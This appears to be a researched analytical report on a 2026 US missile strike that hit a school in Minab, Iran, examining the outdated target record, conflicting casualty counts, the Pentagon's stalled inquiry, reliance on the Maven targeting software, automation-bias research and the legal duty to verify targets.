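Journalists at several news organisations compared images of the site. CNN's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* (Cohen, Bordeaux and Mezzofiore) reports that the school and a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard shared a compound in 2013 and had a fence between them by 2016. The New York Times (2026) gives the same range. The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* gives a narrower one, reporting a wall in 2015 and separate entrances between the middle of that year and early 2016. Bloomberg's investigation, which the Los Angeles Times carried, says only that the work appears to have been complete by 2017. These dates don't conflict, because an image that shows the wall gives only the latest date by which it could have been built.

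| When | What happened | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | The building and the naval base share one compound | Satellite images |
| 2015 to 2017 | Builders wall the building off and give it its own entrances | Satellite images |
| 2017 | A play area is visible on Google Earth | Satellite images |
| 2018 | Painted walls, a football pitch and markings for assembly and games are visible | Satellite images |
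| 2019 | An American analyst notes the changes in a tool with no link to the main target database | Unnamed officials |
| December 2025 | Dozens of people are in the courtyard, apparently playing | Satellite images |
| Before the war | The site, still classed as a Guard facility, becomes a recommended first-day target | Unnamed officials |
| 28 February 2026 | Tomahawks hit the school, one of more than 1,000 targets that US forces strike in 24 hours | Video, satellite images and unnamed officials |

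By the time of the strike, the wall was about ten years old and the play area at least eight. Under the 2016 target development standards, analysts check the pictures in a folder every five years in peacetime. If this building had a folder throughout, at least one check should have taken place after the play area appeared. It isn't publicly known whether anyone did one. Even a check that found the changes could have had no effect, as the 2019 note shows, because the analyst saw them but recorded them where target planners would not find them. Officials told Bloomberg that other analysts had also noticed the changes.

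Even with the images, it is unclear when the school opened and whether it was still affiliated with the Guard's navy. Officials briefed on the inquiry told The New York Times that the building had not always been a school, and The Washington Post reported that some affiliation may have remained. The Post also found that builders had walled off a medical clinic in the same complex in 2022, and that clinic is a close counterpart to the invented eye clinic.

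### The attack and the dead

The reported times of the attack conflict. The provincial governor put it at about 10:45 a.m., roughly an hour after the bombing of Iran began, and a satellite image from about 15 minutes earlier shows no damage. But Abdollah Karyanipak, whose two sons, pupils aged seven and eight, were killed, told The Washington Post that someone phoned him at about 11:10 asking him to collect them. He said he reached the school at about 11:20 and was waiting at the front door when the first missile hit. A local media organisation with government ties was present at the interview. If he is right, the school was already trying to send the children home.

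According to Bloomberg's sources, two Tomahawks struck the school building and its grounds. Karyanipak remembered one blast, two more five or ten seconds later, and three or four large explosions in all. A video from near the entrance shows at least four plumes of smoke. The count of two could still be right, because other missiles were hitting the base next door at around the same time.

President Trump at first blamed Iran, so journalists worked hard to establish who had fired. The best public evidence is a video from Mehr, a semi-official Iranian news agency, which shows a Tomahawk hitting the naval base and then pans to a huge plume of smoke from the direction of the school. Cohen and colleagues report that neither Israel nor Iran has Tomahawks. Iranian state television also published photographs of missile fragments, but CNN could not confirm where they came from. The video is circumstantial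 evidence because it shows a hit on the base, not the school. The military's preliminary inquiry also concluded that the United States had hit the school, and the UN mission later found reasonable grounds for that conclusion.

Counts of the dead differ, partly because people have combined figures from different sources. Iranian state media reported 182 dead, 168 of them children and 14 teachers. Members of Congress gave a total of 175, including 120 children, in a letter of 8 October to Defense Secretary Hegseth, published by the Office of Rep. Jason Crow (2026). This would mean 55 adults died. Their total is close to the Iranian government's early figure, but their number of children matches Amnesty's lower count. The Korea Times' *House Republicans quash effort to impeach Defense Secretary Hegseth* (2026) gives "up to 168" as the total, although state media had used that number for the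 children alone. *Massie forces House vote to impeach Hegseth over Iran war*, from the Iranian outlet Tehran Times, now uses figures close to Amnesty's.

| Who gives the figure | All dead | Children |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian state media, in SAN | at least 182 | at least 168 |
| Iranian officials, in The New York Times | at least 175 | "most of them" |
| Amnesty International, in SAN | 156 | 120 |
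| Bloomberg, in the Los Angeles Times | more than 150 | at least 123 |
| Members of Congress | 175 | 120 |
| Tehran Times | 156 or higher | roughly 120 |

The lower figures are probably nearer the truth. Amnesty's count implies 36 adults, which is consistent with the Tehran Times' list of 26 teachers as well as parents, a bus driver and a pharmacy worker. An Iranian outlet also has little reason to understate the toll. Even on the lower count, Bloomberg calls the strike the deadliest American targeting error for children this century.

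### How the building became a target

The strike on the school in Minab seems to have hit the building it was aimed at. A person familiar with the strike told The Washington Post that the building was an approved target and that its record identified it as a factory. Another knew of an arms depot on the target list in the same area, but not whether planners had confused it with the school. Bloomberg's sources say the record classed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. These accounts are mostly compatible, since the Guard could own a factory or a depot, but the public doesn't know exactly what the false entry said.

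According to The New York Times's account of the preliminary findings, the DIA's target coding labelled the building as military when the data went to CENTCOM, and officers there used the data to create the coordinates. CENTCOM's officers are responsible for checking the data the DIA sends them. If it is old, intelligence officers are supposed to compare it with imagery or other data from the NGA. In March, investigators did not yet know how the outdated data had reached CENTCOM, or whether the DIA had newer information.

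In Belgrade, an analyst made a bad guess about an address and other people treated it as fact. The Minab record was probably correct when an analyst wrote it, but the building later changed. That kind of entry is harder to distrust, because nobody used a strange method to produce it and the rest of the compound still belonged to the Guard.

The site was also a low priority for review. The DIA had focused more on Iran's missiles, and on China and North Korea, than on Iran's navy. The war plan then made the Guard's naval division one of the first targets, so a record that few people had reason to read in peacetime became urgent within weeks.

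Officials told Bloomberg that the White House's demand for an overwhelming first attack had left less time to finalise targets. The vetting rules described earlier give agencies ten working days for a batch of about twenty targets. A thousand targets would make 50 batches, which would take about two years if agencies vetted them one after another, or 100 days at the expedited pace of 48 hours a batch. Agencies can handle several batches at once, and the United States had already been preparing targets in Iran for decades. But three people familiar with the process told The Washington Post that older targets may not have been vetted again.

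Time pressure is a weaker excuse here than it was in Kunduz or Kabul. The target in Minab was a walled building that could not move, and the United States and Israel chose when the war would start. Commanders could have postponed strikes on any fixed sites that staff could not re-examine by 28 February. Bloomberg's sources say the military reason for haste was to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond. That is a reason to strike missile launchers and headquarters early, but it applies much less to a building that nobody had looked at recently.

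### Bypassed warnings or a missing one?

Two sets of unnamed sources give different explanations for why nobody caught the old record. Three people familiar with the decisions told CNN, according to SAN, that the MIDB and MARS databases had flagged some Iranian target records as out of date and that senior commanders approved strikes on some of those targets anyway. Two of the three said the commanders did this for "expediency" and that it contributed directly to the strike on the school.

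Bloomberg reports that some CENTCOM staff expected Maven, the targeting software, to flag stale information or inconsistencies, but it gave no warning. Officials involved in the inquiry described this expectation but could not explain where it came from. Palantir, which makes Maven, says that finding flaws in the intelligence is not its responsibility.

In Bloomberg's account, nobody noticed the gap. A targeteer who sees no warning, and believes the software would have warned him of a problem, thinks the record has passed a check and doesn't know he is risking lives. By contrast, a commander who sees that a record is overdue for review and approves the strike anyway knowingly accepts a risk, even if he thinks it is small.

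Each approval may look reasonable by itself, but approving many such targets can make at least one mistake quite likely. If commanders approved 100 targets whose records were seven years old, and 1 percent of sites changed use each year, about seven of the records would be wrong. Even at 0.1 percent a year, there would be about an even chance that at least one was wrong. These are the hypothetical rates used earlier, and CNN's sources did not say how many targets were flagged.

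The two accounts also call for different fixes. If the problem was an unnoticed gap, telling staff what Maven does not check, or adding the missing feature, would help a great deal. If commanders had warnings and dismissed them, they could dismiss another alert too. Blocking a flagged target until somebody had looked at a recent image would do more good. In the second case, responsibility also shifts from the people who trained the staff and set up the software to the commanders who waived the review.

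Both accounts can be true because they concern different people and different systems. The warnings were in the databases, but the staff were relying on Maven. A flag in MIDB may not have been visible to Maven users. In that case, commanders could have waived the reviews for a whole group of targets while staff further down the line saw entries without warnings and assumed the software had found nothing wrong.

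The accounts could explain each other. It's easier to dismiss a warning about an old record if you believe another system will catch any record that is actually wrong. A commander might have accepted what he thought was a small risk because he was mistaken about later checks. This is speculation, but the experiments on shared monitoring show the same pattern.

The accounts would conflict only if they described the same people, because someone who had seen and dismissed a warning on the Minab record could hardly claim later to have been waiting for one. An inquiry with access to the computer logs should be able to settle this by checking whether that record carried a warning, who could see it and who cleared it.

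Neither account suggests that a commander knew the building was a school. CNN's sources accuse commanders of ignoring a warning that the record was old and so could be wrong. But nobody has claimed that the commanders read the 2019 note, which contained evidence that the record was wrong.

It's also unclear how much the two accounts support each other. Bloomberg's sources were directly involved in the inquiry, and CNN's may have drawn on some of the same findings. Any of these people might prefer to blame another office. Bloomberg's account could be compatible with early reports that seem to contradict it. Officials told The New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, but they were asking whether software had picked the wrong building. Bloomberg's sources say that people trusted software to notice a mistake already in the record.

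CNN's account is the more damaging of the two because, if it is accurate, the Pentagon had a working safeguard against old records and senior officers switched it off when it was most needed.

### The team nobody asked

No civilian-harm team reviewed the site, and officials in the inquiry do not know whether a review would have raised doubts about the building.

Someone whose job was to find out where the children of Minab went to school would have had a fair chance of finding this school without opening the target record. The school operated openly, and Reuters found archived copies of its website. According to *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026), the copies show the school next to the Guard's compound.

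The workload is the main reason for doubt. If a civilian-harm review takes one hour per target, which seems optimistic for a compound in a foreign town, CENTCOM's former team of ten would need two and a half working weeks to review a thousand targets. The one person left after the cuts would need about six months. Even the full team would probably have had to choose which sites to examine, and it might not have chosen a building recorded as a military facility.

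### What the government has said

The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility. On 7 March, a week after the strike, Trump said it "was done by Iran". Two days later, a reporter asked why nobody else in his administration was saying so, and he replied he didn't know enough about it. He also claimed Iran might have Tomahawks, but promised to accept the result of the inquiry.

He became less willing to accept American responsibility as the evidence for it grew. On 24 June he said, "I don't think it was us." In July he told Fox News that old intelligence or an American mistake was possible, but that he didn't think there could be a conclusive report. According to Cohen's CNN report, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, he also suggested, without evidence, that images of the missile fragments might be "AI generated".

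Hegseth has mostly declined to discuss the strike while the inquiry continues. In March, he promised that the inquiry would be thorough and said that the United States never targets civilians. At a Pentagon briefing that month, he accused Iran of firing missiles from schools and hospitals. When The Washington Post asked his office for evidence of this, the office referred the newspaper back to his remarks.

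Admiral Cooper, who heads CENTCOM, told Congress in May that the investigation was "complex" because the school was on an active cruise missile base. That description is surprising, because the school had had its own wall and entrances for ten years. An active base next door would explain why American missiles were landing in the area, but not why the school building was listed as a separate target.

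### An inquiry that does not end

The military normally studies the results of a strike in three stages. Within a week of the Minab strike, analysts had completed the first two, which cover basic questions such as whether the weapon hit its intended target. Their work indicated that the United States was responsible. The third stage, which the DIA almost always carries out, is a review of all the relevant imagery and other intelligence. Cohen reports that nobody had ordered this review by early July. His sources called that unprecedented for such a noteworthy strike.

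In 2025 a DIA assessment of this third kind undermined Trump's claim that American strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear programme, and Hegseth later fired the agency's director. The sources said that Pentagon and CENTCOM leaders' motive was to avoid a repeat. A US official told CNN instead that the case obviously needed a full independent investigation, which was meant to replace the third stage.

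The official has a point, since the DIA supplied the incorrect label and would have been examining its own work. But one of Cohen's sources said that the two reviews could have happened at the same time. The investigation also did not stay independent for long. In April, a general from outside CENTCOM, whom the Pentagon has not named, submitted an initial report to CENTCOM, the command that had carried out the strike, and CENTCOM has held it ever since. The official said the failures went back years and needed further examination.

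The secrecy makes it harder to learn from the strike. Investigators interviewed people who had taken part in it, but according to Cohen's sources, CENTCOM allowed only a handful of officers to see what they had said. American commanders were still choosing targets in Iran at the time. If the interviews revealed that staff were relying on Maven for a warning it did not give, the people preparing the next target list most needed to know.

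The United States was quicker to explain the Belgrade bombing. Pickering explained the error to the Chinese government about six weeks after the bombing, and Hamre and Tenet testified in public a month later. The pressure for an explanation came from China in that case, but the United States was at war with Iran in 2026, so most of the pressure to explain the Minab strike has come from Congress.

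The Army's inquiry into another attack shows that the war need not keep investigators from finishing. On 1 March, the day after the Minab strike, an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers at a command post in Kuwait. CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike after criticism* reports that the Army briefed at least three of the soldiers' families on its findings in mid-November. The comparison is imperfect, because that inquiry concerned an enemy attack and the Army has not published its report either.

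### Congress asks for the report

Members of Congress began asking questions within two weeks. In March, 121 members of the House wrote to Hegseth about civilian casualties in the war. In April, a group of Democratic senators asked him whether staff had used AI to develop the target. In June, senators tried to withhold his travel money until he submitted the investigation, according to ABC News' *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report* (2026).

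On 13 July, more than two dozen Democratic senators, led by Kirsten Gillibrand, gave the administration a week to disclose the investigation's findings. They wanted an unclassified version and a plan to prevent another such strike. A Pentagon official replied that the investigation was ongoing, Stewart and Ali report. Officials involved in it have told Bloomberg that it had been nearly complete for months.

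By mid-October, Hegseth's advisers were telling Pentagon staff that the Pentagon would not publish the report until after the November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. On 20 October a reporter asked Hegseth what he had to say to the families. He answered, "There's still an investigation ongoing, and when it's time to release it, we will," in an exchange that the journalist Aaron Rupar posted in full (Rupar, 2026).

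The report had still not appeared when the elections passed. On 22 November the causes of the strike were still officially unexplained, according to 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026). This Russian regional site was summarising an article in The Atlantic, so it is a weak source, but its account is consistent with everything the Pentagon had said until then. Trump was considering new strikes on Iran, according to the same summary.

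Some members of Congress tried to remove Hegseth instead. Thomas Massie, a Republican from Kentucky, introduced eight articles of impeachment, one of which accused Hegseth of dismantling the safeguards for civilians before the Minab strike. CBS News' *House blocks Massie's effort to impeach Hegseth, voting to kill resolution* (2026) reports that the House blocked the resolution on 10 November.

The House Armed Services Committee's version of the annual defence bill includes a measure by Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, that would require the Pentagon to give the committee the final report within 30 days of its completion. The Senate's draft would also require the release of this and other civilian-harm investigations.

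The 30-day period in the House measure begins only when the investigation is complete, and the Pentagon has said since March that it is not. If the final law keeps this wording, CENTCOM could delay the deadline indefinitely by keeping the investigation open. A fixed date would be much harder to avoid. The measure also requires the Pentagon to send the report to a committee, but that would not by itself make the report public.

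No final bill had settled this by the end of November, when *Congress Is Cutting a Defense Deal. Who's Checking the Strategy?* (Huber, 2026) described the negotiations as continuing. In early December, Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reported that another part of the bill was still in doubt. Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027, and The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) notes that they have promised intense oversight of the Pentagon. They will then chair the committees that can subpoena the report, even if the Pentagon considers it unfinished.

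## Software that assembles targets and the people who check it

The Minab report may eventually explain why some CENTCOM staff expected Maven to warn them about old records. Software like Maven now handles much of the work between a target record and a commander's approval, so the same misunderstanding could happen elsewhere. Maven is decision-support software, which gathers, ranks or presents information and leaves the decision to a person, but it can still change how carefully people check.

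### What Maven does

Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon effort to analyse drone video with AI. *Palantir's AI Powers US Strikes in Iran War* (International Business Times) describes how Palantir, an American data company, became the main contractor and built the much broader Maven Smart System. *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024) reports a five-year contract to extend the system to thousands of users at five combatant commands. In a March 2026 memo, the deputy defense secretary said Maven would become a "program of record", which gives it a lasting place in the Pentagon's plans. Allies are buying it too. *Poland Purchases Palantir's Maven Software* (Weeks, 2026) reports that Poland signed a contract in November for five years of access, worth about $300 million.

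Maven combines more than 150 data inputs, according to the Los Angeles Times. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) lists satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted communications among them. Maven shows the data in one interface, classifies possible targets and ranks them. It also recommends weapons and assembles strike packages, which are plans that match weapons to targets. People remain involved at every stage. The Washington Post reports that a three-star commander usually approves the targets, though sometimes someone more senior does.

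| Stage | What Maven reportedly does | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Records | Takes in existing intelligence | Update the entries |
| Nomination | Suggests targets and ranks them | Decide which to put forward |
| Coordinates | Supplies a precise location | Check that it is the right site |
| Choice of weapon | Recommends a weapon | Plan the attack |
| Legal review | Drafts a legal justification | Give legal advice |
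| Approval | Shows the options on a dashboard | Approve or reject the target |
| Assessment | Helps to evaluate the strike | Judge whether it succeeded |

If the eye clinic's old record were entered into this system, it would list the building as an ammunition depot. A program that ranks sites by military importance could put it near the top for the same reason a human planner would. It might then recommend a suitable weapon and supply coordinates for the roof. All of these outputs could be correct for a depot without being evidence that the building is one.

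Several kinds of AI do this work, and they make different mistakes. The Washington Post reports that the American version of Maven runs partly on Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. According to Military Times, Claude ranks targets by strategic importance and drafts the legal justifications. Image recognition is a separate task, and Military Times reports that Maven identifies objects with roughly 60 percent accuracy. That figure has little bearing on Minab, where the mistake was already in the database.

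The legal drafts are worrying. If the software writes a draft from the target record, the lawyer receives a well-organised argument based on the same unchecked facts. The draft may save the lawyer time on legal analysis, but it doesn't help establish what the building is.

It is unclear how long Claude will stay in the system. Anthropic refused to allow its use in fully autonomous weapons or for domestic mass surveillance, and by March the Trump administration had begun replacing it with rival models. In June, *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV, still described Anthropic as a supplier to the Pentagon's classified networks. A different model would have the same problem with an outdated record unless someone gave it other evidence to compare with the record.

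### Maven in the Iran campaign

In past conflicts, staff took hours to list proposed targets and assess how each fitted the operation's aims. People involved in the Minab inquiry told Bloomberg that Maven had condensed much of this work into several minutes before the attack on Iran. The Washington Post's sources say Maven suggested targets, ranked them and supplied their coordinates.

The Decoder reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, while Military Times says that Maven generated hundreds of coordinates in that time. Neither figure shows that the software discovered these sites. A former senior defence official told The Washington Post he would be surprised if the Minab building had not already been on a target list.

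Bloomberg's account of the inquiry supports him. The site entered Maven with its old classification, alongside other potential targets, and came out recommended as a target for the first day. Maven therefore probably helped turn an old entry into an urgent one. The New Indian Express points out that the available reporting does not establish that an AI system independently decided to attack the school.

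Former military officials and Palantir have blamed people for the strike. The company's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, told CBS News that "the Bloomberg reporting is wrong" and that human error was the likely cause, according to Asianet Newsable's *PLTR Stock At Record High*. He also said that people should wait for the final investigation. Human error probably explains why the record was out of date, but not why some staff thought Maven would detect this.

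### One more party to rely on

Palantir says that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". Its head for the UK and Europe, Louis Mosley, told the BBC that responsibility always remains with the military. The Pentagon agrees. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a defence official says that the operator of an AI tool and the chain of command are responsible for its lawful use.

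Palantir and its customer largely agree on who is responsible, but a targeteer cannot learn from that agreement which checks the software has made. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts told Bloomberg that the government has primary responsibility for the data, but that users often come to understand such tools differently from how the contract describes them. Some Palantir employees also work inside CENTCOM's headquarters to keep the software running, which could easily lead staff to think the company handles more than it does.

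Maven can therefore become another stage at which everyone thinks the target has been verified. The people who maintain the database may expect CENTCOM to check its age, while CENTCOM's staff expect Maven to flag problems. Palantir expects the government to supply sound data. By the time the list reaches a commander, it has been through the database, the software and the staff, but possibly nobody has looked at the building.

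The missing warning can badly mislead people. Suppose 10 of 1,000 records are wrong. A targeteer who believes that Maven flags nine out of ten wrong records will think an unflagged target has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong. If Maven makes no such check, the chance is still 1 in 100, so the targeteer has underestimated the risk by a factor of ten without misreading anything on the screen.

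After the strike, Palantir added features that re-examine the intelligence behind a target, looking for inconsistencies and reasons to disqualify it. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the features had already caught some anomalies. Sankar described the features as AI that double-checks work "outside the process that we own". By November, TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) was describing the company's new focus on civilian protection.

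These features are probably an improvement, but they also give staff a better reason to trust an unflagged record. If the new check finds half of the wrong records, five of the ten remain, and staff now know that the list has been checked by software. They need to know how many errors the check misses, and they can't learn that from the phrase "some anomalies".

### How long can anyone look at a target?

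A small staff can now prepare a very large number of targets. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) describes how the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used Maven to do targeting work with 20 people, when the same work had required 2,000 in 2003. If staff must review 1,000 targets in a day, the time they can spend on each one depends on how many people share the work.

The table assumes that everyone works a 12-hour shift without a break and does nothing else. The last column keeps the total number of people the same but requires five specialists to each look at every target, for example an intelligence analyst, an imagery specialist, a targeteer, a lawyer and an operations officer.

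| People reviewing 1,000 targets | Time per target, one person checks each | Time per specialist, five people check each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43 seconds | 9 seconds |
| 10 | 7 minutes | 1 minute 26 seconds |
| 20 | 14 minutes | 2 minutes 53 seconds |
| 100 | 72 minutes | 14 minutes |
| 2,000 | 12 hours, with half the people unused | 4 hours 48 minutes |

Twenty people would have less than three minutes for each specialist check. That may be enough time to read a summary, but hardly enough to find a recent image of a compound, compare it with older ones and work out who uses the building.

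Adding analysts does not give the commander more time. One commander who personally reviewed all 1,000 targets in a 12-hour day would have 43 seconds for each. If he spread them over five such days, he would have about three and a half minutes. In practice, commanders rely on briefings and approve lists of targets, and staff may have reviewed many of the targets years earlier. A final approval can add little at this pace, but these figures are not evidence of how long anyone looked at the Minab file.

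Defense Intelligence Agency analysts work inside CENTCOM, but a person familiar with the process told The Washington Post that the volume of data and targets could have overwhelmed them.

Preparing targets faster doesn't have to mean checking them less. Sankar says one person can now do in four hours what used to take 50 people two weeks. If each person worked 80 hours over those two weeks, the work has fallen from 4,000 hours to four. Spending 20 minutes checking recent imagery and public maps for each of 1,000 targets would take about 333 hours, or a twelfth of the time saved. His figures are a company's claim about its own product, and he did not say how many targets the work covered. But if they are even roughly right, commanders would have time for these checks.

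American forces seem to have used much of the time AI saved to strike faster. According to International Business Times, Sankar said that AI let them carry out more than twice as many strikes a day with significantly fewer analysts. For a fixed building with an old record, those hours would have been better used to get a new image.

### What happens when people check a machine

Automation bias can lead people to follow a machine's wrong advice or to miss a problem because the machine has not flagged it. The best-known military example is mostly the first kind of mistake.

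On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado that was returning to Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Patriot system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. The British inquiry found that the criteria for this classification were too broad, and that the Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They had received no friendly identification signal from the aircraft and believed a missile was coming towards them.

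Ten days later, Patriot missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, examined the Patriot's performance in the war and found that the system operated largely automatically and that its operators had been taught to trust the software. That was a sensible way to prepare for a barrage of missiles, when hesitation could kill people on the ground, but there were thousands of friendly flights over Iraq and few enemy missiles. Even a small rate of false alarms could then mean that most of the tracks that looked hostile were friendly aircraft.

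Target planners usually have much longer than a minute to decide, and they don't face an incoming missile. Experiments suggest that people can defer to a machine in calmer conditions too. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries for *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). Participants tried to identify aircraft and could change their answers after receiving advice that the researchers attributed to either a human analyst or an AI system.

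People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Automation bias was greater among people with a little knowledge, then levelled off among those who knew most. A short training course could therefore make staff trust a tool more without teaching them enough to recognise its limits. Responses also depended on how difficult the task was and how competent the adviser was said to be. The participants were members of the public, so trained targeteers may behave differently.

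*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Colin Holbrook and colleagues, 2024) describes another experiment, in which people looked at images of possible targets in a simulated drone mission and tried to tell enemies from civilians. A robot then agreed or disagreed with each answer at random. When it disagreed, people reversed their decision in most cases, and their accuracy fell from about 70 percent to about 50 percent, no better than guessing.

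Holbrook's participants saw each image only briefly, so they had good reason to doubt their own memory. A targeteer with a clear photograph of a playground should be harder to persuade. But a targeteer who has only the target record has no image to compare with the machine's output, and may defer to it even more than the participants did.

In Bloomberg's account of Minab, staff made the second kind of mistake, because they relied on a warning that never came. The circuit-board experiment described earlier is closer to this situation, since students who worked after a seemingly reliable robot missed more of the defects it had failed to mark. This kind of mistake is also hard to discover afterwards. An investigator can ask why an officer accepted a bad recommendation, but an officer who relied on a missing warning may not remember making a decision.

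### Twenty seconds per target

The most serious public allegation about rushed human checks concerns Israel's war in Gaza. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (2025) discusses Maven alongside two Israeli systems, Gospel and Lavender. Gospel reportedly recommends buildings and other structures as targets, and Lavender reportedly identifies people.

In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation of the Lavender system in *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call*, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said the system had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants in the first weeks of the war. The officers said people often spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was male. They also said the military knew the system was wrong in about 10 percent of cases.

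The Israeli military denied this description, saying it does not use an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently.

If the officers are right, checking that a target was male was almost useless against the most likely error, which was wrongly marking a man as a militant. At 20 seconds each, one officer could approve 37,000 names in about 26 eight-hour days, and with a 10 percent error rate, about 3,700 of those names would be wrong. This assumes that the error rate applied to the whole list and that officers approved every name, neither of which Abraham's sources established.

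Part of the dispute is over words. People could call a database that combines information about people and scores them either a cross-referencing tool or a system that identifies militants. The claim about 20 seconds is more specific. The military replies that its rules require independent examination, but officers may not follow the rules, especially under pressure. Anonymous interviews don't settle the claim either, but logs of when analysts opened and approved each file could largely settle it.

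American reviewers may have spent much longer on each target in Iran. Most of those targets were buildings or equipment, so reviewers could check the record of a target against a photograph. That check helps only if someone looks at a recent photograph.

### What software could catch

People noticed the changes at the Minab site but failed to get them into the right database. Computers are good at catching such omissions. Each night, a program could compare every target record with notes in other systems, recent images and public maps.

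Several targeting experts hope for an automated check against sites such as Google Maps that would send anomalies to a person for review, according to NDTV. Pentagon officials also expect AI to corroborate information by comparing data from several platforms, according to the revised targeting doctrine they approved in April 2026 without announcing it. The doctrine warns against relying too much on AI without human oversight, and an appendix notes that "automation is not a replacement for human thinking or proactive communications".

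The case for these tools is strong even if they make many mistakes. Suppose 10 of 1,000 records are wrong, and a program finds eight of them but also flags 5 percent of the correct ones. It would produce about 58 warnings, including about 50 false alarms. At 20 minutes each, checking them all would take about 19 hours, so two reviewers could finish in a day. That is far better than an alert based only on age, which could flag almost every old record on the list.

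In Minab, the program could have produced a warning from the analyst's note, the satellite images or the school's website if it had had access to them. Maven's 150 inputs did not help because many sources help only if at least one contains the missing fact and the software compares that fact with the record.

The sources also need to be independent. A program that compared the databases used before the Belgrade bombing would have found that they agreed on the embassy's old address, and might have reported higher confidence, even though the phone book listed the current address.

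Shanahan, the former head of Project Maven, told The Washington Post that supplying current and accurate data had always been the biggest challenge. Software can reduce that problem by finding contradictions, but someone still has to correct the data.

### Does Directive 3000.09 apply?

People discussing AI in American targeting often refer to Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. The current public version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), covers both autonomous and semi-autonomous functions. Once someone activates it, an autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without further human intervention, while a semi-autonomous weapon attacks targets that a person has selected.

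Maven does not fire anything, so on a plain reading the directive does not cover its use in preparing a target list. The directive can apply when a weapon's own software suggests and ranks targets for its operator, but a separate program that does the same for hundreds of weapons appears to fall outside it. Even where the directive does apply, it exempts semi-autonomous weapons from senior review. The Minab strike could probably have happened as it did without violating the directive.

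Officials add to the confusion when they talk about a "human in the loop". A Pentagon official told NOTUS that the directive maintains that a human operator has always been in the loop. But according to CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, the 2012 version neither required a human in the loop nor used the phrase. A former official whose office rewrote the directive said in War on the Rocks that people had misunderstood the original, with some outside the Pentagon thinking it was stockpiling killer robots and many inside believing that autonomous weapons were banned.

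Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, notes that this phrase has lacked a clear definition. It could mean spending an hour reviewing new imagery or a few seconds looking at a dashboard.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and called for annual reviews after that. No new version appears to have been made public by early December, although the Pentagon could have issued one without announcing it, as it did with the targeting doctrine. The memorandum also ordered a separate policy on governing AI in national security systems and new methods for testing them. The policy and testing methods could matter more for Maven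 than the directive does, because they are not limited to weapons.

In a letter to Hegseth on 12 June, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, asked how the updated directive would prevent friendly fire caused by targeting recommendations from decision-support systems. He also asked which civilian-harm staff were working on the risks of such systems. He requested answers by 26 June but had not heard back when he spoke to NOTUS the following week.

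Congress could set clearer rules for target planning. The Senate's draft defence bill would forbid the military to use AI to plan attacks without appropriate human judgment, and would require covered systems to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. Investigators could use such records to see what a reviewer had seen in a case like Minab. The House version leaves more to the Pentagon. Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 directive before returning to research, told NOTUS that Congress could make a difference by writing into law the human role in decisions about force. But the Senate draft does not define appropriate human judgment, so a commander who gave each target 43 seconds might still comply.

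## The legal duty to verify and who answers when it fails

A commander who allows 43 seconds to review each target may comply with the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, but must also comply with the law of war. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is military. They must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't military, and take "constant care" to spare civilians.

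Neither the United States nor Iran has ratified the protocol, but most lawyers regard the duty to verify as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined the treaty. Kumar (2026) writes in *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?* that the United States accepts the general duty of precaution as customary law.

The Pentagon's Law of War Manual requires people using force to distinguish between lawful and unlawful targets "in good faith based on the information available to them at the time". Kumar, of Human Rights Watch, contrasts this with the position of Australia, Côte d'Ivoire, the Netherlands and France that an attacker needs accurate intelligence beforehand, including the location of protected sites. Under the American wording, a planner who relied on an old record can more easily argue that it was the information he had. Under the four countries'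 position, he would also have to explain why he had nothing better.

### What "feasible" means

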